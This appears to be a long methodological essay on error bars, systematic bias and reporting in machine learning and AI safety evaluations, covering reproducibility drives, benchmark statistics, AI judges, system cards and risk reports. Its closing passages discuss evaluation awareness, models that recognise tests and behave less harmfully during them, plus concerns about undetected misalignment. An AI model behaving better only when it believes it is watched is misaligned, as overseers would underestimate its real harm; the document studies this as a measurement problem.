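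The 67% is probably too high, because the analysis did not correct for the many comparisons it made. Some of the better published scores will also have been due to luck. Among individual results, 17% had a significantly better earlier score, which is still a lot.

The 39 NIPS papers that gave confidence intervals without explaining them also support Hullman's concern about vague reporting. Recht's point about systematic error does not imply that researchers should stop reporting statistical error. Particle physicists publish both, even when the systematic error is larger. The strongest criticism of the checklist may be that it asks only for statistical error.

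Rerunning a paper's code can expose a bug or an invented number, but it also repeats the original choice of test set and any poor tuning of rival methods. Someone has to change those choices to find a systematic error. Open code makes this much easier, but a reader who only confirms the published score learns little about how well it would hold on other data. Recht's claim that nothing would have been built if the field had followed classical statistics is impossible to test.

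In *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes on the role of statistics in the development of language models* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman called the NeurIPS checklist stupid and bureaucratic, but said language models might still benefit from new statistical ideas. He also mocked the checklist's reference to a "96%" confidence interval. Two sigma corresponds to 95.4% for a normal distribution, and Gelman saw no value in specifying the ends of an interval so precisely.

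### Repeating published work

Releasing code helps only if people use it. In the NeurIPS 2019 reproducibility challenge, participants signed up to reproduce the results of 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted. Many participants were students doing it as a course project. Reviewers assessed 84 reports and selected a few for publication in a journal. Pineau and colleagues did not grade each paper pass or fail, because most findings were too detailed to reduce to a score.

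In June 2025 Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. NeurIPS has since adopted a broader version of the idea. According to its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the long-running reproducibility challenge became an official track of the 2026 conference. The track accepts confirmations and partial replications as well as failed ones, so researchers don't need to overturn a result to get published.

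The papers must first pass review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal with no annual deadline. They appear there rather than in the NeurIPS proceedings, so they may carry less prestige than ordinary conference papers.

AI agents have made it possible to check far more papers. Between 15 July and 2 August 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts machine learning models and data, and AlphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, ran a public effort to repeat work from that year's ICML. In a guide called *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face told the agents to identify a paper's claims, try to reproduce each one and record what they did in a logbook. An automated judge then assessed the logbooks.

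Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 people took part and produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge's verdicts were mixed:

| Verdict | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | About 1,135 | 51% |
| Every claim reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | About 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from independent teams | 242 | 11% |

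The categories overlap, and the figures do not mean that 23% of the papers were wrong. The effort covered 35,908 claims, or about 16 per paper. If every claim were true and the agents and the judge wrongly rejected 1.6% of them at random, a paper with 16 claims would still have a 23% chance of at least one rejection (1 − 0.984¹⁶). The same look-elsewhere effect also weakens the encouraging figure, because verifying one claim out of 16 is easy.

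Full reproductions may have been rare partly because some papers lacked code or data and some agents ran smaller versions of the original experiments. A failure could therefore be due to the replication instead of the paper. The 242 conflicts show that one attempt is often not enough to determine whether a result can be reproduced.

Incentives may also have influenced the results. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) explains that verified claims counted on the leaderboard, so participants had a reason to choose claims that were easy to confirm. One of the smaller prizes was for the best falsification or negative result. The organisers checked the winning logbooks themselves, but the overall figures come from the automated judge. The results are most useful as a list of claims that deserve a closer look, and others can use the public logbooks to examine them.

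### Reviewing a plan before the results exist

Neither error bars nor replications reveal the experiments that authors ran and left out. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect the data, is meant to prevent this selection. Machine learning researchers tried it at a 2019 workshop of ICCV, a computer vision conference, and at NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021. Authors submitted a proposal without results, and reviewers judged the idea and the planned experiments. Authors whose proposals were accepted then ran the experiments and reported the outcome.

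The method has the same purpose as blind analysis in physics. It also removes the need for a record score, because reviewers make their main decision before there is a score. Gelman values preregistration but, in a comment on Hullman's post, said he would not require it.

Preregistration is harder to enforce in machine learning than blinding is in physics. The muon collaboration could not learn its answer until outsiders revealed the clock's true rate, but a machine learning researcher can often run a small experiment privately in an afternoon, see which method wins, and then register a plan to compare the methods.

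## Error bars and hidden biases in language model evaluations

In the seed studies of 2017 to 2021, researchers wanted to know whether a training method would work as well when repeated. People who test language models usually want to know about one finished model, so variance between training seeds doesn't affect their claims. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, randomness in the model's answers, and biases in the test.

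Benchmarks have also become smaller. ImageNet had about 100,000 test images, but FrontierMath began with about 300 problems, SWE-bench Verified has 500 software repair tasks, and MLE-bench has 75 tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, attribute the trend to the expense of hard, specialised questions. One benchmark of 510 legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million to label.

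### Miller's formulas

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought together the standard statistical methods for such tests. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The standard error then describes how much the score would vary from one draw to another. For questions marked right or wrong, it is the familiar √(p(1−p)/n). If answers can earn partial credit, the formula is

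> SE = √( sum of (score on each question − average score)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Both formulas assume that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several answers wrong at once. The clustered standard error allows for this:

> clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

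Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions, i and j, from the same group. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole passage, most of these products are positive and the error grows. Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic models, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | What related questions share | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio |
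|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | The same maths problem in different languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | A passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

When two models answer the same questions, the error of the difference between them depends on r, the correlation between their scores on individual questions:

> SE of difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

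Miller illustrates this with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. On the 5,000 problems of the MATH benchmark, Galleon scores 65.5% and Dreadnought 63.0%, with standard errors of 0.67 and 0.68 points. If the scores were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.67² + 0.68²), or about 0.96 points. But the models tend to find the same problems hard, and the correlation r between their scores is 0.5. The formula then gives a standard error of 0.68 points, and the 95% interval for Galleon's lead narrows from 0.6–4.4 points to 1.2–3.8 points.

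Dreadnought's leads of 3.1 points on a programming benchmark and 2.7 on MGSM are not statistically significant, though someone counting wins would prefer it. Ignoring the clustering in MGSM would make that lead appear significant, at about 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.6. Miller recommends publishing the correlation along with the scores and their errors so that readers can make the comparison themselves.

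Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a comparison needs. Under plausible assumptions, detecting a true 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 970 independent questions. Miller therefore suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, far more than many existing benchmarks have.

### These questions, or questions like them

Asking each question several times reduces the chance variation in the answers. Let V be the variance between questions in the model's chance of answering correctly, and W the average variance between attempts at the same question. For n questions with K attempts each,

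> SE² = (V + W/K) / n

More attempts per question reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which makes V equal to 1/12 and W equal to 1/6. Unlimited attempts would remove two thirds of the variance, and only more questions could reduce the rest.

V doesn't always belong in the error bar. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that a benchmark score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so V drops out and the squared error is W/(nK).

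With 300 questions and the values of V and W from Miller's example, the two errors in percentage points are:

| Attempts per question | Error of benchmark accuracy | Error of generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.7 |

Treating ten attempts at each of 300 questions as 3,000 independent answers gives an error of 0.9, which is wrong for both quantities.

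Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, the usual formula gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. The formula's intervals were valid for generalized accuracy, but repeated attempts made them narrower.

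A generalized linear mixed model narrowed the intervals further. This statistical model assigns each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. Its intervals are reliable only if these extra assumptions are roughly right, though analysts can check some of them against the data.

The mixed model also reveals differences that an average hides. Some of the language models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, one on simple tables and one on the validity of logical arguments. They tended to get a given table question consistently right or wrong, but varied more between attempts at the same argument question. Repeated attempts would therefore help more with the arguments, while more questions would help more with the tables.

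A developer who says only that a model scored higher on GPQA Diamond needs benchmark accuracy, but one who says that the model is better at science needs generalized accuracy. The weak point of generalized accuracy is that it treats the benchmark's questions as a random draw. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% chose any of their questions by random sampling. More than a third relied at least partly on data that was easy to get. If the questions are unrepresentative, the interval can be narrow but centred on the wrong value.

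### Too few questions

Miller's intervals rely on the bell-curve approximation, which the central limit theorem justifies for large samples. Bowyer and colleagues showed that this approximation makes intervals too narrow on small benchmarks. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

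That shortfall is modest, but the formula fails completely for scores of 0% or 100%. If a model answers all 20 questions in a test correctly, p(1−p) is zero and the interval has zero width.

The fault lies in calculating the error from the observed score. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, instead includes every possible true accuracy p that is compatible with the observed score p̂:

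> |p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1−p) / n )

The 95% Wilson interval contains every accuracy p for which the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is calculated from p itself. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the lowest such p is 84%. A model with that accuracy would have a standard error of 8.2 points, so a perfect score is just within 1.96 standard errors, and the interval runs from 84% to 100%. For one harmful answer in 100, it runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. The interval never extends below 0% or above 100%. It also has a width above zero even when a test finds no failures, which matters for safety claims.

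Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which treat every accuracy as equally likely at first and then update on the results. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the interval is 84% to 99.9%. Bayesian methods extend more easily to related questions and to comparisons between models. In the simulations with clustered questions, Miller's clustered formula also gave poor coverage when data were scarce, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters performed well at every sample size.

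Bootstrapping did not solve the problem either, because resampling 20 correct answers always produces 20 correct answers. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, confirmed this weakness in a larger set of simulations and advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 questions. Arawjo also found that an adjusted version of the ordinary formula was more dependable in the worst cases than Bowyer's Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same right-or-wrong questions. The best replacement is still disputed, but both papers reject the bootstrap for small tests.

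Small tests also lead to poor choices. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a developer has eight prompts for sorting customer support messages and chooses one by comparing their scores on 20 messages. Arawjo repeatedly drew 20 messages at random from a set of 120 and found that the developer would pick an inferior prompt 43% of the time.

### Too few sources

A benchmark can have many questions but contain little information if many of them are variations of the same problem. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (November 2026), Qiu tested a small language model on sets of 100 school maths problems from a collection whose creators had generated them from templates by changing the names and numbers. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Ordinary 95% intervals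 were the same width in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

If m problems come from each source and their results have a correlation of ρ, the standard error should be larger by a factor of

> √( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

Dietterich's overlapping data splits required the same correction. Here ρ was 0.74, so with ten problems per template the correction multiplies the ordinary error of 3.4 points by 2.8, giving 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. The 100 problems provided about as much information as 13 independent ones.

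Correlation between related tasks is a smaller problem in other benchmarks. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, but for a typical system the correlation between results within a project was only about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 points to 9.0, so the 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones.

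A test with very few sources can't reveal how much those sources differ. With ten templates, intervals from resampling whole templates covered the true score 85% of the time. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from separate data, such as the published results of earlier systems. Particle physicists similarly use control data to measure a background.

Evaluations of computer-use agents, which operate software by clicking and typing, produce results that are related at several levels. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 15 phone apps with 387 kinds of task. Each task's data, colours and starting screen can be varied, and the agent can be run several times on each version. Three runs per version is typical. In simulations based on real results, the usual 95% interval from three runs covered the true success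 rate only 25% of the time. Most versions were either very easy or nearly impossible for the agent, so the three runs usually agreed and the interval had zero width. Wilson intervals covered the true rate about 95% of the time.

For the score on the whole benchmark, the team tested bootstraps that redrew different layers of the data:

| What the bootstrap redraws | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
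| Runs only | 17% |
| Runs and versions of each task | 56% |
| Runs, versions and tasks | 95% |

Someone who reruns an agent many times and reports only the spread between runs may therefore publish a very small and very misleading error.

### A poker bias that moved

All these methods measure statistical error. Seryakov, a former CERN physicist, supplemented Miller's paper with a discussion of systematic error, illustrated by a small poker experiment. Seryakov gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, the same weak hand against opponents with different names and recorded how often it raised the bet.

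Seryakov first gave the model's opponents one male and one female name. The model treated them differently, and Seryakov concluded that it was sexist. Testing five male and five female names, with 400 runs each, changed that conclusion. The model seemed to react to particular names, playing more aggressively against Charlotte and much less aggressively against Emma. Seryakov then raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1, which makes the answers more random. The apparent biases moved to other names, and some changed direction.

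More runs with the first two names would only have made the first conclusion look more certain. The experiment is weaker evidence about the later changes. Ten names at two temperatures make 20 comparisons, and about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. Seryakov does not describe a correction for this, so some of the variation between names may be noise.

### Prompts, temperature and test setup

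Prompt wording affects scores, though how much depends on the task. The eight prompts in Arawjo's demonstration scored between 35% and 65% on one set of 20 messages, but each score had an interval about 40 points wide, so that range is weak evidence of an effect from wording. With 80 messages, the analysis identified the worst prompt as inferior 97% of the time. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proposes treating prompt templates as a sample, like questions, and estimating how much performance varies among them from a few attempts at each. This would turn part of the systematic error into statistical error, as long as the templates represent the wordings people use.

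Researchers sometimes set the temperature to zero to make a model's answers repeatable. Miller warns that this can make matters worse. Suppose a model's chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 33% and 100%, giving an average score of 67%. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets every question where that chance is above 50% right and the rest wrong, and its score rises to 75%. The eight-point change is a systematic error in any claim about the model at its normal temperature. Averaging several answers at the normal temperature would reduce the noise without introducing this bias.

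How people access a model also matters. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant through the public ChatGPT page and through the API, the programming interface most evaluators use. They asked every question three times in each setting, with and without web search. The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge.

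| Access and setting | BBQ accuracy (%) | SafetyBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| API, no search | 81.9 | 88.5 |
| Chat page, no search | 79.1 | 85.9 |
| API, with search | 77.8 | 80.6 |
| Chat page, with search | 75.9 | 84.4 |

Web search lowered accuracy in every case, by as much as 7.9 points. On SafetyBench, it also changed which scored higher, the API or the chat page. The gaps between the two without search are less certain, since the gap on BBQ was not quite statistically significant. In the least consistent setting, the model changed its answer between runs on 21% of the questions.

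For a SafetyBench score of 88.5% on 203 questions, the statistical error is about 2.2 points. Changing the access and search settings moved the score by more than three times that amount, close to the 8.7-point spread that DeepSeek-AI found between agent programs. Other features of a test can also affect the score, including whether the model recognises that it is being tested.

### Questions the model has already seen

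Contamination occurs when benchmark questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model may then score well by remembering them, and a larger sample of the same questions won't reveal the problem. Roughly four in ten benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues reused data from earlier benchmarks, which increases the risk because that data may already be widely available online.

D'Oro and colleagues measured how well a program could score on a benchmark from memory alone. They recorded a leading model's successful runs and wrote a small script that repeated the same clicks and keystrokes without reading the screen.

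| Benchmark | Model's success rate | Script's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (same starting point every time) | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (same starting point every time) | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (varied data, colours and screens) | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script could beat the model because it needed only one success to copy. If a model succeeds at a task half the time, three recorded attempts have an 87.5% chance of including at least one success, which the script can then repeat every time on an unchanging benchmark. This is a worst case, since the script was built from runs on the same tasks it was tested on. It shows how large the weakness of fixed benchmarks can be, but not how much of any real model's score comes from memory. The team also designed DigiWorld, the benchmark on which the script failed.

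One defence against hidden bias is to keep the test questions secret. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Testing on hidden data is closer to the blind analysis used in physics than testing on a public set is.

### AI judges

Essays, advice and other open-ended answers have no answer key, so evaluators often use another language model to grade them. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, notes this practice and calls automated evaluations "increasingly central" to comparing models. Language model graders tend to give higher scores to longer or more confident answers, among other biases.

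Researchers usually check a language model judge against a sample of human grades and, if the two agree well, treat the judge's scores as human ones. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems to see how often this leads to a false finding. For yes-or-no grades, one common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Even at a kappa of 0.81, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect", a biased judge could produce false findings about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

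On rating scales, the risk was, counterintuitively, highest when agreement was between about 0.8 and 0.9. This is probably because a consistent judge produces less noise than an inconsistent one with the same bias, so the bias is more likely to appear as a statistically significant difference.

Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

> corrected average = judge's average on all answers + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on a random sample

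The second term estimates the judge's bias, and the final error bar includes the uncertainty in that estimate. In an example with simulated data, a developer changes a writing assistant to produce plainer and shorter text. The judge gives longer answers higher scores, and it rates the new version 0.08 points lower out of 25 (interval −1.15 to 0.98). The judge appears trustworthy because its overall agreement with the human grades is 0.83. After the scores are corrected with 15 human grades for each version, the new version leads by 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32). The true improvement in the simulation was 1.5 points.

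The human grades serve the same purpose as the Z boson decays that physicists at CMS used to calibrate their detector. Evaluators have to choose the human-graded sample at random, and they can't also use it to improve the judge. The correction assumes the human grades are correct, so it doesn't remove biases that people share with the judge.

### What researchers and developers publish

Most benchmark papers have used none of these methods. Of the 445 papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers appeared at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, mostly in the later years. The 16.0% figure is approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately across all the review's questions. It is still far below the 80% of recent graph-learning papers that report standard deviations.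 The two counts use different rules, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a blog post for the 2026 ICLR conference, concludes that suitable methods already exist but that adoption is uneven. Developers have begun to add error bars to their charts, though often without saying what the bars mean. Arawjo's (2026) *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* gives several examples:

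| Organisation | What its published error bars show |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The result of "bootstrap sampling within problems", with no confidence level |
| Google DeepMind | Accuracy ± standard error |
| Scale AI | A ± figure with no explanation except the word "range" |
| Epoch AI | Standard errors, but labelled as such in only two views of the data |
| METR | 95% confidence intervals, clearly labelled |

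Arawjo came across these examples, so they don't show how common each practice is. But unless error bars are labeled, readers can't tell a weak result from a strong one. If two models have equally large, independent errors and their ±1 standard error bars just touch, the gap between the scores is 1.4 standard errors of the difference. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If their 95% intervals just touch, the figure is about 0.6%.

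Anthropic's label is also ambiguous. Taken literally, resampling "within problems" redraws the model's answers but keeps the same questions, so the error bars would show only the uncertainty in the model's accuracy on those questions. With ten attempts at each of 300 questions, as in the earlier example, such a bar would be ±0.7 points. An error bar for the model's accuracy on similar questions would be ±1.8 points.

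## What AI safety papers and system cards report about uncertainty

Safety researchers rely on the same kinds of benchmarks and AI judges as other researchers, so their results have the same statistical errors and hidden biases. They usually acknowledge that their results are uncertain, but much less often quantify the uncertainty. A model may also recognise a safety test and change its behaviour, a problem that no particle physicist faces.

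### Admitting uncertainty and measuring it

In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks for harms such as toxic language, bias and help with dangerous requests. They found an acknowledgment of uncertainty in 198 of them (94%), usually in a disclaimer. The bar was low, since mentioning any source of variation, such as disagreement between graders, was enough. They did not count how many benchmarks measured uncertainty, but found that benchmarks typically report a single rate without a confidence interval.

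Two smaller surveys found much the same. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on leading models, some by developers and some by outside testers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) coded ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue acceptable goals.

| Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 210 safety benchmarks | Identifying a source of uncertainty | 94% |
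| 20 evaluation reports, 2023 to 2025 | Discussing limitations | 90% |
| 10 alignment papers | Discussing remaining risk or uncertainty | 90% |

In each survey, a smaller share of documents met the stricter standard. Only eight of the 20 evaluation reports discussed their limitations thoroughly. None of the ten alignment papers cited an independent check of its central claim, although with so few papers the 95% interval runs from 0% to 28%. Navaie separately audited eight alignment papers for organised lists of uncertainties with numerical estimates of the remaining risk, and the papers scored near zero.

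Navaie contrasts this with mainstream machine learning, where papers "routinely report confidence intervals" or p-values but neglect deeper problems such as faulty assumptions. The paper gives no count to show that such reporting is routine, and most available counts contradict it. Confidence intervals appeared in 32% of the papers on tabular data at NIPS 2017, and only 16% of language model benchmark papers up to 2024 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Graph learning is the exception, with about 80% of papers now giving standard deviations. The claim that papers neglect deeper problems has better support, since even the NeurIPS checklist covers only statistical error.

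AIR 2024, a safety benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, reports how often models refuse dangerous requests but gives no intervals for these rates, which can mislead readers. An AI judge, checked against human graders, decides whether a model refused each request. Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, refused 100% of the requests about self-harm. All the models' scores in this category are multiples of 1/90, which suggests that it had 90 requests. The Wilson interval for 90 refusals out of 90 runs from 96% to 100%, so the model could fail to refuse about 4% of such requests.

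A refusal rate also says little about how much harm people will encounter, because some dangerous requests are much more common than others. Yu and colleagues therefore multiplied each failure rate by the share of such requests in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For Claude 3 Opus, this gave:

| Type of request | Failure rate on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Estimated failures among all queries |
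|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 31.2% | 5.93% | 1.85% |
| Violence and extremism | 17.2% | 0.79% | 0.14% |

One failure rate is less than twice the other, but the estimated exposure is about 14 times as high. WildChat's users may not be typical, so these figures are rough. They still show that a narrow interval around a benchmark score would not measure the uncertainty about harm in real use.

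Estimates of harm need their own intervals. In another illustration, Yu and colleagues estimated that copyright violations would cost a platform with 1,000 daily users about $10,000 a year. They multiplied the number of queries by several rates and by a typical court award of about $32,000, the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale. Two standard deviations either side of that midpoint cover awards from $345 to $2.9 million. Across that range, the estimated annual cost runs from about $100 to $900,000, even with the other factors held fixed.

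The expected cost should also be based on the average award rather than the median, because a few huge awards pull the average up. If the logarithms of the awards are normally distributed, the average is about 14 times the median, and the expected cost is about $140,000. The paper presents its figure only as an order-of-magnitude illustration, but using the average raises it by about an order of magnitude.

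### What STREAM requires

AI developers publish many of their safety tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for how these reports describe benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. STREAM grades how fully a developer describes a test, not the test itself.

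For each item, a report can earn minimum or full credit. The requirements for uncertainty are:

| Credit | What the report must give |
|---|---|
| Minimum | A confidence interval with its confidence level, or another suitable measure such as a standard error |
| Full | The above in text, a table or a clearly labelled graph, and the number of runs for each model |

The standard's model answer describes an invented system that scored 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Another example gives the same system a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If that is the spread between runs, the interval for ten runs would be ±5.1 points (1.96 × 8.2/√10), nearly the same as the ±5.2 in the model answer. The interval therefore seems to leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. A report could earn full credit with such an interval, although D'Oro and colleagues found that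 intervals based only on reruns covered the true score of their benchmark 17% of the time.

STREAM also suggests reporting the highest score as well as the average. The highest score is the cautious one to report in a test for dangerous knowledge, because one dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm, although it would exaggerate the result in a claim that a model is capable. The highest score tends to rise with the number of runs, so readers also need the average.

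The standard emphasizes systematic error more than the NeurIPS checklist does. Under the standard, developers should report which version of the model was tested, which safeguards were on, how the testers prompted the model, and whether the score changed under other conditions. If an AI judge graded the answers, developers should report how well it agreed with human experts or another judge. They should also state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance.

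### Three model reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM reporting standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports appeared before the standard, so the developers could not have followed it.

| Model report | Test | Items at least partly satisfied |
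|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

These reports were among the most detailed of their time, so other developers' reports would probably have scored lower. The scoring involved judgment, and the three scorers had helped to write the standard. For most tests, two of them scored separately before comparing answers, and they gave the companies a chance to object.

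All three developers used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its results. However, it left out the human expert scores that the other two included, so its readers could not tell whether the model's score was high.

OpenAI's result on the same test shows why an interval is not enough. In the format OpenAI used, each question had one correct choice, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models a harder format in which they had to select every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had suggested that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, possibly because both models had reached the highest score it allowed. Repeating the easier test would have narrowed the interval without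 correcting that impression.

Seven of the 23 applicable items went unmet in every report. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities, or a specific result that would have overturned the conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that security concerns explain some of the gaps. In those cases, STREAM lets a developer show the details to an outside body and publish that body's statement.

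Missing details are also common outside weapons tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for AI models and found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature. But developers were the only source for just 0.8% of safety results, compared with 15.1% of results from tests of AI agents.

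### Risk levels expressed in words

System cards also contain overall judgments, which are harder to put error bars on than test scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers a single model released both as Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

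In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. A physicist who begins to doubt an instrument can widen the error bar without changing the measured value. A one-word grade combines the estimate and its uncertainty, so readers can't tell how much each contributed to the change.

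Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It gives four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. Each line supports only a weaker conclusion, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

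Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if their faults are independent. If the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 1 and each of the four lines of evidence divides them by three, the final odds are 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. But if all four share a flaw, together they may be worth no more than one of them, which would leave the probability at 25%. For the same reason, the muon collaboration treated its systematic errors as fully correlated between runs that used the same equipment.

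The report's listed limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This could weaken both the tests of current models and the experience with earlier ones, and outside testers using similar methods could have the same problem. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reached findings consistent with Anthropic's view that the September model remained well below the company's human researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November card for the next version also includes a METR report.

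### METR's time horizons

METR does publish intervals for its best-known measurement, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and reads off the 50% point. To find the interval, it redraws groups of related tasks, then individual tasks and then attempts. Two of its estimates from 2025 were:

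| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | About 1 to 4.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |

The upper bound of the second interval is 11 times the lower bound because METR had too few long tasks to tell where the model would begin to fail. A reader who saw only the two central values would conclude that the horizon had doubled. The intervals overlap, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but the overlap does not show that the models were equally good, because both attempted many of the same tasks.

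The interval applies only to tasks like METR's, which mostly have clear goals and can be scored automatically. Everyday work is often messier, so applying the horizon to a whole job adds a systematic error that the interval does not include.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It causes a systematic error if the model behaves differently as a result. Let h be the rate of harmful behaviour when the model does not recognise a test, k the rate when it does, and a the share of test runs in which it does. The test will measure

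> measured rate = (1 − a) × h + a × k

In an invented example, a model behaves harmfully in 2% of ordinary cases but in only 0.2% of cases it recognises as tests, and it recognises 60% of the tests. The measured rate is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 0.2% = 0.92%, less than half the true rate of 2%. Increasing the number of runs from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the statistical error from 0.30 to 0.03 percentage points but does not correct this bias.

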